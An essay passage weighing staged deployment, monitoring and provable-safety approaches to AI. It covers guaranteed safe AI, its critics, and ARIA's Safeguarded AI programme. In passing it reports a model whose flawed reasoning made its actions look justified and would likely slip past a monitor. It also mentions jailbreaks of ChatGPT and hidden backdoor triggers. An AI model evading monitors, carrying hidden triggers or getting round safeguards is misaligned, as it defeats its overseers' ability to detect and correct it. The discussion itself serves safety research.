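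One reply is to treat tests before release as only the first stage of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only after a 24-hour review, during monitored use inside the company. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing permission to run them. Developers would then observe how a model behaves in use instead of predicting it, but this can work only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

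The monitor also must not depend on the model's own account of events. In another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The robot's range finder avoids this weakness because its readings don't depend on the planner's reasons. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a limit on what it can reach. UK AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and cutting off internet access does this for many kinds of harm. But an agent that needs the internet for its work can't be fully protected this way.

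### Guaranteed safety and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide guarantees before they release a system. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The braking robot is a small example. The figures for its brakes and sensor are the world model, the rule against hitting obstacles is the safety specification, and the calculation that it stops 0.2 m short serves as the verifier.

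Advocates of robustness guarantees mainly argue that tests can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer or an intruder can also build a hidden trigger into a model, and cryptography can make the trigger extremely hard to find without already knowing what it is. Advocates also credit a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering with making bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade.

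Besides an absolute guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. Two of them, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, made a stronger claim in 2023, that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Critics often target that claim. The weaker guarantee avoids some of their objections, but more computation only brings the estimate closer to the probability in the world model, so if the model is wrong, the estimate will converge on the wrong number.

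Critics of these proposals answer that a proof about symbols doesn't guarantee safety in the physical world. Engineers can prove that the software on a Mars lander follows its design, but not that the lander will arrive safely. The disagreement is clearest over machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues want these machines to make a sequence only after a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The proof requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It supports AI tools that write verified software, but argues that they cannot replace other work on AI safety.

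Recht, writing about optimal control rather than guaranteed safe AI, is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that optimal control gives designers a false sense of rigour, because they minimise the cost function they wrote down and get a system that is fragile in every respect they left out. He trusts years of work with simulations and pilot programmes, through which engineers learn what the cost function omitted.

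The history of bridges fits both his view and that of Dalrymple and colleagues. Bridge builders had theory, but they also had thousands of earlier bridges to learn from, and they still add a safety factor because they don't fully trust their calculations. Learning from failures works when a failure is survivable and the next one will resemble it. It helps less when an attacker looks for anything the engineers haven't seen yet, or when the first failure is a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues most want guarantees for these cases, but in many of them, such as a new virus, the necessary world model doesn't exist.

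Safeguarded AI, the research programme based on these ideas, has moved towards problems that are easier to model. David Dalrymple designed it for the British research agency ARIA, and it began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple said general models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would soon be available anyway.

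Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote in May 2026 that the programme had moved £18 million from that part to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. It still plans to work later on energy grids, supply chains and other physical systems, including on designs with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

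ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to its critics' arguments. However, the change moves the work to software, where the critics' main objection is weakest because a program's code is already an almost complete model of what the program does. There is also evidence from an earlier DARPA programme that the approach works for software. Red teams tried to break into vehicles running verified software, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the verified components resisted the attacks. The tests covered only intrusion, so they don't show that the helicopter was safe to fly.

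No comparable demonstration exists for an AI system whose effects depend on biology or on what people do, so the critics have the stronger case on that point so far. But Recht still sees a use for the mathematics. He argues that if a problem appears in a simple linear system, engineers should not just hope that it will be absent from a harder, nonlinear one. Doyle's optimal controller was fragile on a plant with only two states. A designer who trains a far larger policy to act on noisy measurements therefore has good reason to test it with the wrong input gain before trusting it, even if no one can calculate its margin.
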